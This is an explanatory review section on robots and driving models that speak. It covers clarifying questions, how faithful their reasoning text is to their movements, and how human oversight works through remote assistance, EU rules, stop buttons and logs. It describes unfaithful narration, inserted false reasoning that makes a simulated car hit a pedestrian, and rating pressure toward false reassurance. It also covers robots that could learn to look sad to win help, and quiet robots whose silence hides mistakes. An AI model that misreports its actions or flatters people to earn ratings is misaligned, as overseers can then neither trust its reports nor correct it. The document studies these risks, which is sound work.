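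The planners' failures are harder to excuse because these models could have written a question at any time. Under the default prompt, they almost never did when several objects matched. This is evidence against expecting a model to ask just because it can interpret the scene and phrase a question. It isn't evidence against giving speech and movement a common set of options, because the same planners held back far more often once the prompt allowed it. The prompt and the training seem to matter more than which output the model uses for speech.

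CollabVLA and Ask-to-Act trained robots to ask questions, and both completed more tasks with questions than without, although Ask-to-Act's planner asked far more than it needed to. CollabVLA, Ask-to-Act and Ask-to-Clarify do not report how often the robot interrupted people after a clear request. KnowNo, by contrast, uses a calibrated rule with a chosen error rate and a measured help rate, although overconfident planners remain a problem for it.

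Researchers could compare the three views directly by using the same sentence in pairs of scenes, one with a single bowl and one with two. A robot that always asked would fail in the one-bowl scenes, a robot that never asked would fail in the two-bowl scenes, and neither could tell from the wording which scene it was in. Wu and colleagues' benchmark comes closest to this, but its clear and unclear questions differ in wording, which is how a model that couldn't see the room did so well.

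## Whether a robot's words match its movements

When a robot says "I'm picking up the plastic bowl", the listener needs to know whether the arm will do that. If one network produces both the speech and the movement from the same images, there is some reason to expect them to match, but no guarantee. A network can contain information that has no effect on the robot's movements, as Grant and colleagues found when π0.5 carried out tasks they had told it not to do.

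Most of the evidence concerns not speech but the reasoning text that some VLAs write before they move. Researchers can edit this text and measure what the arm does next.

### Agreement and dependence

Researchers can test for agreement, meaning that the robot does what its words describe, and for dependence, meaning that it would have moved differently if the words had been different. Both matter for faithfulness, the degree to which a robot's words reflect what determines its movements.

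Suppose a robot that has to put a bowl in the microwave writes "the right bowl is metal, so I will take the left one" and then takes the left bowl. Its words and movements agree in all 100 trials. But the plastic bowl was on the left in every training recording, and the robot has only learned to reach left. If a researcher changes the text to "the left bowl is metal, so I will take the right one" and leaves the images alone, the arm still goes left, so the robot fails the test of dependence. If someone swaps the bowls, the robot may describe them correctly and still put the metal one in the microwave.

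In symbols, the researcher compares

$$\pi(A \mid o, w) \qquad \text{with} \qquad \pi(A \mid o, w')$$

where $A$ is the movement, $o$ the observation (including the instruction), $w$ the robot's own text and $w'$ the edited text. If the two are the same for every edit, the words have no influence. If they differ, the researcher still has to check that the movement changed in the direction the new words describe.

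A robot's movements can also depend on its text without agreeing with it. For example, its arm might move toward whichever bowl the text names and then knock it over.

### Cutting the reasoning short

Duan, Zhang and colleagues (2025) measured how much a robot's movements depend on its text in *Fast ECoT*, without rewriting any of the text. They wanted to speed up a VLA that writes out the task, a plan, the current subtask, a movement command and the visible objects before each action. Each step took about five seconds. Their method reuses text from the previous step and generates the parts in parallel, and the fastest version takes about 0.7 seconds. It also lets the arm move before the new text is ready, so they wanted to know whether the text still affected the movements.

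To find out, they stop the model after the first $i$ parts of its reasoning, make it predict a movement $A_i$ immediately, and compare that with the movement $A$ that it produces after the full text:

$$AF_i = \lVert A_i - A \rVert_1$$

The right-hand side adds up the differences in every dimension of the movement. In a made-up example, suppose the model moves 2 cm right and 1 cm down after the full text. If the text stopped after the plan, the model would move 3 cm left and 1 cm down, a distance of 5 cm from the full-text movement. If the text stopped after the subtask, the model would move 1.5 cm right and 1 cm down, a distance of only 0.5 cm, so naming the subtask accounts for most of the change in movement.

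Over 1,000 steps of simulated tasks, the faster method kept roughly the original distances for most parts of the reasoning. The version that moves without waiting for new text generally had smaller distances, probably because its text was out of date. Even when the model wrote no reasoning, its movement was fairly close to the final one. Duan and colleagues suggest this is because they started from a version of OpenVLA, which moves without reasoning.

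A large distance proves that the missing text would have changed the movement, but not that the text's meaning would have caused the change. A half-finished text is an unusual input, and it might disturb the arm as any strange string would. The distance also doesn't show whether the final movement did what the text described. A small distance doesn't prove that the text has no effect on the movement, since the later parts may only repeat what the earlier parts had already established.

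### Replacing the text

Nonsense text can disturb a robot about as much as a meaningful change to its text. In *When Reasoning Helps Action*, Karnik, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested DeepThinkVLA, a model in which one network writes a short text and then produces ten steps of movement. They ran the same 100 simulated episodes several times with different text in place of the model's own.

| Text the model received | Tasks completed | Gripper commands that differed from the original run |
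|---|---|---|
| Its own | 86% | – |
| Corrected | 89% | 19.1% |
| Opposite action, such as "release" for "grasp" | 91% | 18.8% |
| Gibberish | 90% | 22.2% |
| None | 91% | 18.6% |

The gripper commands changed slightly more often with gibberish than with text describing the opposite action. None of the edits detectably changed the success rate or how close the gripper came to its target, although 100 episodes are too few to rule out a difference in success rate of up to about ten percentage points.

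DeepThinkVLA's words also matched its movements poorly. In a larger test, about 81% of its texts stated an intention to grasp or release something. In the ten steps that followed, the fingers moved as stated 9.0% of the time, moved the opposite way 14.9% and otherwise hardly moved. Fingers that hardly move aren't necessarily a mismatch, because the robot may first have to reach a bowl before grasping it. The opposite movements are more worrying. When the text described a release, the gripper closed nearly three times as often as it opened, though some of those texts may have referred to a release several steps later.

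Trinh, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Altered Thoughts, Altered Actions*, found that the meaning of the text can strongly affect what the same model does. When they replaced the names of objects in the instruction, for example changing "turn on the stove" to "turn on the cream cheese box", success on ten simulated tasks fell from 97.3% to 11.5%. They then kept the wrong instruction but inserted the reasoning that the model would have written for the right one. Success rose to 59.3%, with gains on all ten tasks. The inserted text was the only input that still named the stove, so the model must have used its meaning.

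The opposite edit did harm. With the right instruction and the wrong names in the reasoning, success fell to 76.5%.

These results are compatible with those of Karnik and colleagues if the network relies on its reasoning mainly when nothing else identifies the task. Karnik and colleagues left the correct instruction in place, whereas Trinh and colleagues removed it and used ten tasks that all took place in the same scene, so the images didn't reveal the goal either. In three other sets of tasks, where language was less necessary for identifying the task, wrong names in the reasoning lowered success by only 3 to 6 percentage points, compared with 19 in the shared scene. This matches how VLAs treat instructions when the layout reveals the task.

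A developer who measures a model's dependence using one set of tasks therefore can't assume that the result holds for another. Even in the favourable case, the correct text didn't fully restore performance. Success was 38 percentage points below normal, whereas Trinh and colleagues had predicted a shortfall of 5 to 15 points.

### Checking movements against the plan

A developer can try to prevent the mismatch while the robot runs, instead of measuring it. Wu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Do What You Say*, define a gap in "embodied" faithfulness as the mismatch between a robot's written plan and the physical outcome of its movements. They trained π0 to alternate between writing and moving, following OneTwoVLA's recipe. On one set of familiar tasks, its plans were always right, and most failures happened because the arm did something else, such as picking up the cream cheese when the plan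 was to pick up the soup.

One remedy for a mismatch between a robot's written plan and its movements relies on the model producing a different movement each time it samples one. After the model writes the next step of its plan, the system generates ten candidate movement sequences and simulates the result of each. GPT-4o then receives the written step, an image from the start of the task and an image of the predicted result, and judges whether the step would be complete. The robot carries out the first sequence that passes.

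If each candidate has a 30% chance of matching the plan (an invented figure) and the candidates are independent, the chance that at least one of ten matches is

$$1 - 0.7^{10} \approx 0.97$$

A robot that usually fails to carry out its own plan would nearly always succeed if a perfect checker chose among its candidate movements. But checking more candidates doesn't help if the model never produces a suitable movement.

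In simulation, the method completed 94% to 97% of familiar tasks. On new combinations of familiar steps, it outperformed the alternatives by up to 15%. Changing the camera angle and background made every method perform worse, but this one still succeeded 45% of the time, more than 17% ahead of the next best.

These gains depend on good predictions. Wu and colleagues used copies of the simulator itself, which predict the outcome far better than a real kitchen robot could. They suggest that real robots use a learned world model or a digital replica of the scene. They also report that the checker can be wrong about fine contact between the gripper and an object, or about scenes where one object hides another.

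The check enforces agreement between the robot's words and its movements, and so makes the movements depend on the words. If someone changed the plan from the left bowl to the right one, the checker would reject reaches to the left, even if the words had no effect on the movements the network produced. This is a reason to have something outside the model compare its words with its movements. But the check doesn't make the plan correct, and if the robot plans to heat the metal bowl, the check helps it do so.

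### Driving models that explain themselves

Driving provides the clearest case in which agreement and dependence do not occur together. In *VLADriveBench*, Nguyen, Guo and colleagues (2026) measured both in three models that write about the road before they plan a path. To measure agreement, they compared the speed change described in the text with the car's actual speed change. To measure dependence, they replaced the text and kept everything else the same. As a control, they put each model's own text back through the same procedure, which changed nothing.

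A model called ORION had high agreement between its text and its driving, from 74% to 100% depending on the situation and the distance to the hazard, but its words seemed to have no meaningful influence on the car. One of its own texts that had accompanied braking shortened the predicted path in 81.9% of steps, by an average of 0.44 metres over three seconds. When the researchers shuffled the words into nonsense, the figures were 81.4% and 0.43 metres. Repeating the single word "depicts" shortened the path more, by 0.85 metres. ORION's text and driving probably agreed because both responded to the same images.

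The text and driving of Alpamayo 1.5, a driving model from Nvidia, agreed much less often in some situations. As it approached a stopped car, at 10 to 20 metres, they agreed only 13% of the time, partly because the model had already slowed to a crawl while its text still called for slowing down. But changing the text changed the driving in the expected direction. On an empty road, text about a pedestrian or a stopped car shortened the planned path, and text about accelerating lengthened it. After 5.9 seconds of driving with text about a stopped car, Alpamayo's car was 20 metres behind where it would otherwise have been.

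An observer who only compared words with driving would have trusted the wrong model. The influence of Alpamayo's text on its driving is useful, but it also means that false text can cause a crash. Nguyen and colleagues put a pedestrian near the kerb and repeatedly inserted text describing the road as clear. The car hit the pedestrian in all four trials, although it always stopped when Alpamayo wrote its own text. With the pedestrian in the middle of the road, it crashed in three of four trials. With a car blocking the lane, the false text had no effect.

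The sizes of these effects are uncertain because the researchers tested Alpamayo in a simulator unlike its training data, which may have made it rely less on its cameras and more on its text. Karnik and colleagues provide some support from a different simulator. They trained a separate model to estimate, word by word, whether Alpamayo's reasoning was going wrong and steer it towards better continuations. This raised the share of correct reasoning from 75.9% to 90.0%. On 300 difficult drives, collisions fell from 15.3% to 10.7%. Only the text had changed, so it must have affected the driving. Across all 888 drives, the fall was too small to distinguish from chance.

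The same treatment improved DeepThinkVLA's reasoning but not its task performance. The accuracy of its statements about whether it was holding something rose from 69.3% to 90.2%, while its success rate went from 78.9% to 78.3%.

This comparison counts against the idea that sharing a network makes a robot's words reliable. DeepThinkVLA writes and moves with the same network, and its text was a poor guide to what its gripper did. Alpamayo generates its path with a separate component, but that component responds to the text. The two systems differ in too many other ways to show that separation helps. Training may also explain the difference. Nguyen and colleagues credit reinforcement learning aimed at matching Alpamayo 1.5's text to its driving, because the text of an earlier version without this training had effects only a third to a fifth as large. But the newer version also had a stronger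 vision-language model and more training data. Karnik and colleagues also note that DeepThinkVLA had reinforcement learning with a similar purpose.

### A critic that checks every step

In *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*, Foutter, Cercola and colleagues (2026) argue that agreement between the final words and the movement is too weak a goal for training. A car could write "a van is blocking the lane, so I will slow down" and then slow down, even though there is no van. They also had an annotator compare 200 examples from Alpamayo before and after reinforcement learning. The planned paths often improved even when the reasoning stayed much the same or got worse.

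They therefore divide the reasoning into a description of the scene, a justification and a decision, and check five links:

- whether the description fits the camera image
- whether the justification follows from the description
- whether the decision follows from the justification
- whether the planned path carries out the decision
- whether the planned path fits the justification

The last check catches a path that technically follows the decision but makes no sense given the reason for it.

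A critic called Pinocchio, a vision-language model with 4 billion parameters, estimates the probability $c_j$ that each link is consistent. It learned from labels that Gemini 3.1 Pro had produced, and its balanced accuracy on new examples was 87%. During reinforcement learning, the driving model receives

$$r = -\,\text{path error} + \sum_{j=1}^{5} \lambda_j \log c_j$$

plus a reward for keeping to the required format. The weights $\lambda_j$ set how much each link counts. With weights of 1, five links at 0.9 contribute about −0.5. If one of them drops to 0.1, the total falls to about −2.7, so a model can't easily make up for one broken link with four good ones.

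On about 20,000 driving scenes from Germany, all five links were consistent 61.4% of the time, compared with 57.5% for a model trained to match its reasoning to an expert's and 43.4% for one trained only to reduce path error. The paper reports these improvements as 4% and 18%, but they are percentage points. The path error was only about 4% larger than with training on path error alone.

The gains partly reflect what the critic could judge. The model did best on the links between reasoning and path. It scored 69.2% on whether the description fitted the image, compared with 76.9% for the model trained on expert reasoning, and Pinocchio was also less accurate on that link. Gemini both labelled the critic's training data and graded the final models, so some of the improvement could come from learning Gemini's particular criteria for consistency.

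More fundamentally, the critic thoroughly tests whether the explanation agrees with the path, but not whether the path depends on the explanation. Foutter and colleagues prove that, with a perfect judge, a fully faithful model would pass all five checks, but they point out that a model that passes is not necessarily faithful. A model could write a flawless explanation and still compute its path without using the text, like the robot in the bowls example that always goes left.

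Researchers can test whether a robot's stated reason is the real one by changing the scene. If a robot takes the left bowl "because the right one is metal", a researcher can replace the metal bowl with a plastic one and see whether the choice and the explanation change. Foutter and colleagues similarly added hazards such as fires and falling cyclists to 66 images of roads. Their model responded suitably in both its reasoning and its path 7.6% of the time, compared with 4.6% for Alpamayo 1.5. Both rates are very low, and the difference is about five scenes against three, which could easily be chance. In one scene, the model trained only on path error wrote that it should slow down for a cyclist but planned to speed up. *CausalDriveBench* (2026) tests models more systematically, with questions about which objects cause the car's behaviour and how the path should change if the scene did.

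### From reasoning text to speech

How far these findings apply to speech depends partly on whether the network that moves the robot receives the words. Reasoning text stays in that network's input, so it can influence the next movement. In Hi Robot and VITA-E, the network never receives the spoken words, so they fail the test of dependence by design. The spoken words may still be accurate, because the same planner writes both them and the command.

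A speedometer is useful because its reading changes with the car's speed, even though it doesn't control that speed. A robot's narration can be reliable in the same way, so the more relevant test is to change the movement and check whether the words change too. For example, researchers could make the gripper miss the bowl and see whether the robot still says "I have the bowl." ELLSA's answers about where a bowl was are a small step toward this test, since the correct answer changed as the robot worked. The test would also suit the joint action-language model, which was built for narration.

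Before correction, about 31% of the statements in DeepThinkVLA's reasoning about whether it was holding an object were wrong. That probably overstates the usual error rate, because Karnik and colleagues built their dataset from scenes in which the model had contradicted itself. But a robot that spoke these errors aloud would tell someone that it was holding a pot when its gripper was empty.

A statement about what the robot will do next is closer to the plans in these experiments, and the lesson from ORION applies to it too. Months of accurate announcements in a familiar kitchen don't show that the robot's words would still match its movements after someone rearranged the cupboards.

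### Words that please the listener

Speech is also open to a pressure that private notes mostly escape, because a developer may reward a robot for how people react to what it says. Suppose people give a rating of 1 when the robot says "I've got it" and 0.6 when it says "I might drop this" (all figures here are invented). If the robot reassures them and then drops the bowl, the rating falls by $k$. With $q$ as the chance of a drop, and assuming that a drop after a warning has no effect on the rating, reassurance earns more whenever

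$$1 - qk > 0.6, \qquad \text{or equivalently} \qquad q < \frac{0.4}{k}$$

If $k$ is 1, the robot does better by reassuring people unless the chance of a drop is above 40%. For it to warn them at a 5% chance, the rating would have to fall by 8. If people often miss a mistake, perhaps because they have left the kitchen, the average loss is smaller and reassuring them is the better choice even more often.

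The problem is worse when the robot's words have little or no effect on its movement. Training can then make the words more soothing without making the robot any worse at its task, so the task reward does not help keep them accurate. When the words do guide the movement, false reassurance may cause failures that reduce the reward. Training would then favor accurate words, but the mistakes made along the way could be dangerous, as in the example of the pedestrian and the text about a clear road.

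The closest evidence comes from automatic judges. Foutter and colleagues warn that an inaccurate critic could train a model toward a false idea of consistency, and their model's weakest results against a rival came on links that the critic judged less accurately. Karnik and colleagues warn that strong steering could exploit errors in the model that scores the reasoning. A listener who judges a robot by how confident it sounds is also an inaccurate critic. In Emmons and colleagues' assistance games, even an assistant that isn't trying to please people may do better by withholding information from those who make mistakes.

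None of these experiments rewarded a robot for a listener's reaction, so the strength of this pressure in real robots is unknown. Developers who train robots on people's ratings could measure it by staging failures, such as giving the robot a bowl too slippery to hold, and comparing how often the robot warns people before and after that training.

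## What the person overseeing the robot gains and loses

A robot that says only true things can still leave a person badly informed, because it also chooses when to speak. That choice affects how well the person can know what the robot is doing, correct it and stop it.

Speech helps with oversight mainly because people can't watch everything. According to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026), the company, which runs driverless taxis in the United States, had about 70 remote staff on duty at any time in February 2026 for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles. That is about one person for every 43 vehicles. Nobody could watch 43 cars at once, so instead of watching, the staff respond when a car sends them a question.

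A good question also comes early enough for the answer to change what the robot does. If the robot asks "the metal bowl or the plastic one?" before it opens the microwave, the person can prevent the mistake without having watched the robot until then or knowing anything about joint angles or token probabilities.

The drawback is that the robot decides what its supervisor hears. An overconfident planner that chooses the wrong bowl doesn't ask about it, so a person who relies on the robot's questions has no reason to check what it is doing.

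### What silence tells a person

Suppose a share $w$ of a robot's steps would go wrong if it went ahead alone. The robot asks a person first on a share $h$ of those steps, and it also asks on a share $f$ of the steps that would have gone right. The chance that a silent step is wrong is then

$$P(\text{wrong} \mid \text{silent}) = \frac{w(1-h)}{w(1-h) + (1-w)(1-f)}$$

The table compares two imaginary robots that would each get 10% of their steps wrong. The talkative robot asks on 80% of the wrong steps and 20% of the right ones. The quiet robot asks on 20% of the wrong steps and 5% of the right ones.

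| In 100 steps | Talkative robot | Quiet robot |
|---|---|---|
| Questions about wrong steps | 8 | 2 |
| Questions about right steps | 18 | 4.5 |
| Silent steps that are wrong | 2 | 8 |
| Silent steps that are right | 72 | 85.5 |
| Chance that a silent step is wrong | 2.7% | 8.6% |
| Chance that a question concerns a wrong step | 31% | 31% |

The person starts by assuming a 10% chance of a mistake. That chance falls to 2.7% when the talkative robot is silent, which is fairly reassuring, but only to 8.6% when the quiet robot is silent, so the person learns almost nothing from the quiet robot's silence.

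The person would have trouble discovering this from the questions alone. For both robots, 31% of the questions concern a real mistake, so the questions seem equally worthwhile. The quiet robot also interrupts only a quarter as often, so many people would prefer it. If they trusted its silence as much as the talkative robot's, they would underestimate its mistakes by a factor of three. This is a form of overtrust, which means relying on a machine more than its performance justifies.

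Small risks also add up over a task. If the steps are independent, ten silent steps in a row include at least one mistake 24% of the time with the talkative robot and 59% of the time with the quiet one.

A person can't assume these figures will hold in another home. The talkative robot might move to an unfamiliar kitchen where 30% of its steps would go wrong. If it remained as likely as before to ask about a step that would go wrong, and as likely to ask about one that would go right, it would ask somewhat more often overall, but the chance that a silent step was wrong would rise from 2.7% to 9.7%.

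### The robot also chooses the question

A robot's question can steer the person towards an answer. Pathak and Krishna recorded what vision-language models asked after a simulated robot had failed. The two models they examined most closely never asked an open question such as "what went wrong?", even when they had just answered that the cause couldn't be determined. When the robot couldn't find an object, one model asked the person to confirm a suspected cause in 97% of its questions, and the other did so every time. The models seldom asked about the cause they were least sure of.

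Suppose a robot drops a bowl and asks, "Was it too slippery?" A person who wasn't watching closely might agree, even if the real problem was the bowl's weight. Pathak and Krishna used scripted replies, so a leading question had no effect on the answers.

Real people can also give a wrong answer to a reasonable question. *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report from the US National Transportation Safety Board, describes a case in Austin, Texas. In January 2026, a driverless Waymo car came upon a school bus that was picking up children with its red lights flashing and stop arms out. The car stopped and sent remote staff the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" An agent in Michigan replied "No", and the car drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out. Five other vehicles also passed the bus.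 Nobody crashed, but Texas law requires drivers to stop for a school bus in this situation.

The car stopped and asked a human agent in plain English before it went on, which is most of what supporters of speech would want. The agent gave it wrong information. The NTSB has not yet determined the probable cause, but the wording of the question may not have helped. The car asked two things at once, whether the vehicle was a school bus and whether its signals were active, so the answer "No" doesn't show which one the agent meant.

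The case also shows that an unnecessary question can cause a mistake as well as waste someone's time. The car was right to stay where it was, and the answer turned a correct decision into a wrong one. Suppose that the talkative robot always follows the person's answer, and that the person is wrong 5% of the time. Its 26 questions would lead to 1.3 mistakes per 100 steps, in addition to the two it makes on steps where it doesn't ask. The total of 3.3 is still far below the ten it would make if it never asked. If the person were wrong 31% of the time, asking would bring no benefit.

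### What companies disclose about remote staff

Self-driving cars are the largest current example of machines that send questions to people, but outsiders can't calculate what it means when a car doesn't ask for help. US Senator Edward J. Markey asked seven companies how often their vehicles need help from remote staff, and all seven refused to say, according to his office's *Remote Back Seat Operators*. The driverless-truck company Aurora wrote only that the frequency varies (Interiano, 2026, *Aurora Responses to Request for Information*). Waymo's head of operations, Ryan McNamara, called the figures trade secrets but added that software improvements had greatly reduced the number of requests per mile.

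The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey treats frequent requests for remote assistance as a sign that the cars are less autonomous than their makers claim. That may be true, but infrequent requests aren't necessarily a good sign. The number could fall because the cars make fewer mistakes, or because they ask about fewer of the mistakes they make. To tell these apart, a regulator would need to know how often the cars make mistakes without asking for help. Markey's office has announced that he will introduce legislation with reporting requirements for remote assistance. Those reports would be much more informative if they included these mistakes as well as the number of requests.

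#### Advice and correction

Remote staff have limited power to correct Waymo's cars, which keep making decisions while they wait for an answer and can reject advice when it arrives. McNamara writes that the cars resolve the vast majority of their questions before a person replies. They sometimes ask as an extra precaution, even when they could confidently go ahead.

This design makes sense because road conditions can change while a person is typing, and a car that followed every instruction would be dangerous if the person made a mistake. In Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' off-switch game, too, a confident robot has little reason to defer to someone who makes mistakes. But a person whose advice the car may ignore doesn't have full control over it, and because Waymo's staff don't monitor the cars between requests, they can hardly correct a mistake that the car doesn't ask about.

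All seven companies told Markey that their vehicles would ignore dangerous advice, but his office points out that the car in Austin followed it. The office also asks whether a slow connection caused the error, or whether the agent lacked a US driving licence, as Waymo's staff in the Philippines may. Neither seems likely, because the car was standing still and the agent was in Michigan. A more general problem is that the car asked whether the bus had active signals because it couldn't tell, and a system that can't tell is poorly equipped to recognise a wrong answer.

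The arrangements differ between companies. Staff at Zoox can see what the car's sensors detect and what it intends to do, so they don't have to rely on the wording of a question. May Mobility's staff suggest driving choices or approve ones the vehicle proposes. Tesla's staff can drive a car remotely at up to 10 miles per hour, according to Markey's office.

The companies also have plans for when nobody answers. An Aurora truck would carry out a safe manoeuvre, such as pulling off the freeway. A kitchen robot needs a similar default, and for the two bowls it could leave both on the counter. If it instead guessed after a minute, the question would give the person only that minute to intervene.

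#### The people who answer

Remote assistance is a job with training and shifts. Aurora's staff work 12-hour shifts with breaks away from their desks, and can report fatigue without penalty. Tesla's typically spend 7.5 hours in their seats. Waymo measures whether its staff answer correctly and how long they take. Timing them makes sense when a car is waiting, but it could also encourage hasty answers to questions like the one in Austin.

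These are the companies' own descriptions of their policies, and they contain no figures on how accuracy changes over a shift. The setting they describe is also very different from a home, where a person cooking dinner has no training for the role and can't hand the robot's questions to a colleague.

In the audits that Tesla describes in its reply, supervisors review random samples of help requests to check that staff took the right action. These audits can reveal bad answers but, like the questions themselves, they can't reveal the times when the car should have asked and didn't. Tesla may check ordinary driving separately, but a company that relied on these audits alone would learn more about its staff's mistakes than about the car's.

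### How people respond to robots that ask

Office robots provide evidence that people will help a machine that asks. *CoBots* (Veloso, Biswas and colleagues, 2015) describes service robots at Carnegie Mellon University that seek human help with tasks they can't do alone, and reports that four of them travelled more than 1,000 km through office buildings in three years. A CoBot that needed someone to call a lift or pick up an object would ask the nearest person. If nobody was nearby, it would e-mail the whole office, according to MIT Technology Review's *Next generation robot needs your help*.

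That record is impressive, but it is better evidence of people's willingness to help than of a robot's ability to recognise its mistakes. A robot that can't press a lift button needs help every time it takes the lift, so its developers can program the request in advance. The robot with two bowls has a harder problem, because it has to work out from the scene and the instruction that it needs help.

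There may also be nobody for a CoBot to ask, which simulations often leave out. In *Mobile Robot Planning to Seek Help with Spatially-Situated Tasks*, Rosenthal and Veloso (2021) studied whether a robot should wait by the lift or go and fetch someone from an office. They surveyed potential helpers on how far they would walk, when they would accept an interruption and how often they would help, then built a planner that aims to keep both interruptions and task time low. This is a better model of a person than a fixed penalty per question, because the burden depends on where the person is and what they are doing. But it relies on a survey, and people may misjudge their own patience.

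#### Wording and timing

*Robots That Ask For Help* and similar systems treat a request mainly as a way to get information, but its wording also affects whether people respond. In *Robot-stated limitations but not intentions promote user assistance* (2016), a robot guided visitors around a multistorey building and relied on them to press the lift buttons. People were more helpful when the robot explained what it couldn't do, but explaining what it intended to do had no such effect. The favour was small and the robot obviously needed it, so the result may not hold when a robot asks a person to judge whether its plan is safe. Still, it suggests that announcing a plan isn't a substitute for asking for help, since "I am going to the second floor" doesn't tell the visitor that the robot can't get there alone.

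A robot can get help in ways that have little to do with whether it needs it. *Encouraging Bystander Assistance for Urban Robots* (2024) cites research in which people were more inclined to help a robot in a collaborative game when it made sad expressions. This could help a delivery robot stuck on a kerb, but it is a worry for oversight because a robot rewarded for getting help could learn to look sad instead of explaining the problem. The paper also notes that bystanders' willingness to help depends on what they are doing, how risky and legitimate the robot seems, and how much they trust it.

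*Analyzing Reluctance to Ask for Help When Cooperating With Robots* (2025) looks at the opposite situation, in which a robot offers help to a person who needs it. Participants often hesitated to ask other people for help because they feared judgement or didn't want to disturb them, and they liked the idea of a robot that offered help without judging them. They also worried that the robot might be intrusive and weren't sure they could trust it. The study recommends that robots avoid responding continuously or too quickly. This is only indirect evidence about questions from robots, but it suggests that people may find even welcome speech intrusive if there is too much of it.

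#### Simulated people are easier to work with

The simulated people in the tests of CollabVLA and Ask-to-Act, and in Pathak and Krishna's experiment, replied to every question and never got tired. The team behind a robot called MICoBot instead used real people and told them to be as indifferent or as helpful as they liked. RobIn Lab's *All User Study Dialog Transcripts* covers 18 participants, six on each of three tasks. In one session, the robot brought a bowl and a package, and the participant told it "Good job." The robot then had to ask them to open the package with scissors. The participant was friendly but hadn't realised that they had work to do, which would never happen with a simulated helper programmed only to answer questions. Each session had a different participant, so the transcripts can't show how someone would feel after living with the robot for a month.

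Studies of narration can leave out the listener. *Joint Action Language Modelling for Transparent Policy Execution* scores its robot's statements by how many words and phrases they share with captions in the data. The paper acknowledges that this can penalise a good statement, such as one that uses "move" where the caption has "place". A more serious problem for oversight is that a statement naming the wrong bowl could still score well, because it could share nearly all its words with the correct one.

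#### When people stop checking

Repeated questions could make people careless, which would weaken the advantage of a robot that asks often. Suppose that the talkative robot proposes a step each time it asks, and that the person looks properly at only some of the questions and says "go ahead" to the rest. If they look at a share $a$ of them and always fix the mistakes they see, the number of mistakes left in 100 steps is

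$$2 + 8(1-a)$$

If the person looks at every question the talkative robot asks, two mistakes remain. If they look at half, six remain. The quiet robot leaves eight mistakes even when the person is fully attentive, so the talkative robot is safer unless the person looks at fewer than one question in four.

Whether people's attention falls that far probably depends on the stakes and on how many of the robot's questions seem pointless. KnowNo asked for help in 92% of its sorting trials, which might be acceptable for an afternoon in a laboratory but not every evening at home. Researchers could measure the effect by having people live with a robot for several weeks and occasionally planting a mistake in the step it proposes. The share of planted mistakes that people noticed would estimate $a$, and the researchers could track how it changed over the weeks.

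### A legal duty to explain planned actions

From 20 January 2027, the European Union's machinery regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), will require some machines to communicate with people. Under Annex III, the requirement covers certain machines that have "self-evolving" behaviour and work with varying levels of autonomy. Where relevant, manufacturers must design such a machine to respond to people appropriately, for example in words or gestures, and to communicate its planned actions to operators in a way they can understand, "such as what it is going to do and why".

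This rule requires the robot to narrate and explain its actions, which is more than most robots in this field can do. But it does not mention asking the operator a question when the robot is uncertain. A robot that had only guessed which bowl the person meant could still satisfy the wording by announcing, "I am heating the left bowl because you asked for the bowl."

The rule also requires explanations to be understandable, but it sets no test for whether they reflect the machine's actual reasons. An inspector who only compared the driving model ORION's text with its movements would probably have passed it, even though the text seemed to have no meaningful influence on the driving.

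The regulation doesn't define "self-evolving", so it is unclear whether the term includes a robot whose network learned from data but no longer changes after sale. The regulation excludes most motor vehicles, which have their own rules. It also excludes household appliances for domestic use if they fall under the EU's rules for low-voltage or radio equipment. A kitchen robot sold to families might count as such an appliance and so be exempt from the duty to explain.

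The duty to explain appears in a list of ergonomic principles that manufacturers must consider to reduce operators' fatigue and stress. The list also includes avoiding monitoring that requires lengthy concentration. A machine can meet both requirements by explaining itself briefly at useful moments, but if it talks too much, listening to it becomes another form of monitoring.

### Safeguards that don't depend on speech

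An emergency stop is the most familiar safeguard that works whatever the robot says. Unlike the spoken "please stop" in Inner Monologue, it should not depend on a language model's prediction.

The European Union requires most machinery to have an emergency stop that works at all times, in every operating mode. Exceptions include machines for which an emergency stop would not reduce the risk. Releasing the button must not restart the machine. Stop controls must also take priority over start controls.

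The regulation has good reason to treat emergency stops as a backup to other protective measures. A stop button helps only if the person notices the problem and is close enough to press it, so someone in the next room depends on the robot to alert them. Stopping the robot may not end the danger either. If it has already put the metal bowl in the microwave and started it, halting the arm leaves the microwave running. A sudden loss of power could also make a gripper drop what it is holding, and the regulation separately requires that held objects don't fall.

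Limits on movement help before anyone has noticed a problem. Under the same regulation, autonomous machines with self-evolving behaviour must not act outside their defined task and movement space. A controller that keeps the arm out of an area where children play, or caps its speed near people, works whether or not the planner is uncertain. But these limits don't reflect what the person wants. Both bowls are within reach and both movements are gentle, so the limits would let the robot heat either one.

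#### Logs and spot checks

A separate log addresses silence more directly, because it can include the steps on which the robot didn't ask. It should record camera images, motor commands, sensor readings and results as well as the robot's words. With only the robot's words, a reviewer would know that it had said "I have the bowl" but couldn't check whether the gripper was empty.

Someone then has to examine the silent steps, which they can do by random sampling. A reviewer who checks 30 silent steps would find no mistakes about 44% of the time with the talkative robot, but only about 7% of the time with the quiet one. A clean sample of 30 is some evidence that silence is safe, and a larger clean sample would be stronger. If the reviewer also checks the steps on which the robot asked, they can estimate how many of its mistakes it asks about, which nobody can learn from the questions alone.

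The European Union's requirements for records are narrower. Manufacturers of autonomous machines with self-evolving behaviour must enable the recording of data on safety-related decisions by software that performs a safety function, and the data must be kept for a year. The records serve only to show a national authority, on request, that the machine complies with the rules. They needn't include an ordinary mistake such as choosing the wrong plastic bowl, and this provision gives the owner no right to see them.

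Even a complete log comes too late to help the person whose bowl is already in the microwave. Developers can use it to see that the robot should have asked, and then change the training or the threshold so that it asks next time. Of these safeguards, only asking before it moves lets the robot find out which bowl the person wants.
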